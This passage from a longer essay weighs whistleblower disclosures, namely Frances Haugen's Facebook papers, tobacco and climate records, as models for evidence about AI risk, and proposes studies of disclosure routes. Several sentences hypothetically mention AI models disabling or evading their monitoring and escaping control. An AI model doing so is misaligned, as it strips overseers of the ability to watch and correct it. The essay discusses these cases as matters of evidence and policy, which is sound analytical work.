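Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, copied tens of thousands of pages of internal research, presentations and staff discussions before she left in 2021. She gave them to the SEC and the Wall Street Journal, and her lawyers gave redacted versions to Congress. The Journal began its series on the documents in September. Haugen identified herself on *60 Minutes* on 3 October and testified to a Senate subcommittee two days later.

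She used several routes at once. Her complaints to the SEC gave her a claim to legal protection, the newspaper reached the public, and her testimony helped senators understand the papers. The redactions mostly hid people's identities, so the company's findings remained readable.

According to one slide, Instagram, which Facebook owns, made body-image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook did not deny that the slide was real, but objected that the figure covered only girls who already had such problems, that some of the research used small samples, and that many teenagers had said Instagram helped them. It then published two of the slide decks with its own comments. This argument was much more useful than the one about Wigand's character, because readers could check the slides and see that the objection to the one-in-three figure had some merit.

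Facebook paused its plan for a children's version of Instagram within two weeks of the first articles. In October 2023, dozens of states sued its parent company, Meta, over harm to young users.

Scientific acceptance took longer. Haugen's papers showed that Facebook's own researchers were worried, but didn't prove them right. The slides reported what girls said about themselves, which doesn't establish what Instagram caused, and outsiders did not get the full data behind them. In December 2023 the US National Academies concluded that existing research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health across the whole population.

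Since October 2025, approved researchers have been able to request internal data from the largest online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act. A similar right for unreleased AI models would let scientists test an insider's claim without waiting for someone to copy company files.

### From past harm to a forecast

The tobacco papers concerned a product that had already killed millions of people, and outside scientists had counted the deaths. Nobody can count the deaths from an AI catastrophe that hasn't happened. A leaked memo in which an executive puts the risk of extinction at 20% would show what she believed, but it wouldn't show whether her estimate was right.

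The cases apply best to the ordinary factual claims that support a forecast. Documents can show that a model disabled its monitoring, that managers cut a month of testing to four days, or that a company told regulators one thing and its staff another. The cases apply less well to the inference from "this model evades monitoring in a test" to "a later model will escape and kill people", which depends on an argument about systems that don't exist yet.

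Bommasani and colleagues argue that good policy can rest on predictions, since nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know it would do great harm. That's true, but physicists had a well-tested theory of what a bomb would do, and AI researchers have nothing comparable for how a much more capable model would behave.

Climate research is a closer parallel. A 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute gave 25% as a realistic estimate of how much carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would rise by 2000. The actual rise was about 14%, so the report correctly predicted an increase but overestimated its size. Anyone could check the forecast later because it included a number and a date. Outside scientists who had seen the assumptions in 1968 could also have challenged them immediately.

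AI companies could make their forecasts checkable in the same way, but much sooner. Suppose Lena's team writes down that the next model, due in five months, will evade monitoring in at least 20% of trials. If the team is right about this and several similar predictions, outsiders have a reason to take its longer-range warnings more seriously. This record would be far better evidence than a private estimate, though it would not prove a prediction of extinction, because a team that forecasts next year's models well may still be poor at forecasting their effects on the world.

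The other big difference is how quickly the evidence can go out of date. The dispute over the library's copies took about five months in 1995, and the papers were just as relevant at the end. In five months an AI company may have replaced the model that a document describes. Courts and regulators would need to decide within weeks for the public to learn about a model while people are still using it.

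### How to find out which route works best

The best comparison would follow similar findings reported through different routes. For each finding, researchers would record how long the company took to fix the problem, how long outsiders waited to read about it, how much of the evidence those outsiders could check, and whether the disclosure helped a rival or an attacker.

Much of this information is in closed files, so only someone with permission to read them could study it. An independent panel could take 100 safety reports that companies, agencies and assessors had finished with at least a year earlier, and judge how many could have been published after removing names and dangerous details. If 80 could have been, confidentiality would be hiding a great deal for little benefit, but its defenders would have a much stronger case if the number were five. The panel would need members from outside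 the industry, and it should publish its reasons for withholding each report.

British law allows ministers to require official recipients of whistleblowers' reports to publish an annual account of those reports, without identifying the worker or the employer. An AI version would have to handle the employer's anonymity differently, because there are so few frontier companies that an account vague enough to hide the employer might tell readers almost nothing.

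Some assessors' contracts require the company's approval before publication. Others could give the company only a fixed period to object to publishing specific trade secrets or security details. If assessors under both kinds of contract tested similar models, researchers could also compare how many serious findings each group published and how many harmful leaks followed. Companies might give assessors with freer contracts less access, so researchers would also have to count the tests that companies refused to allow.
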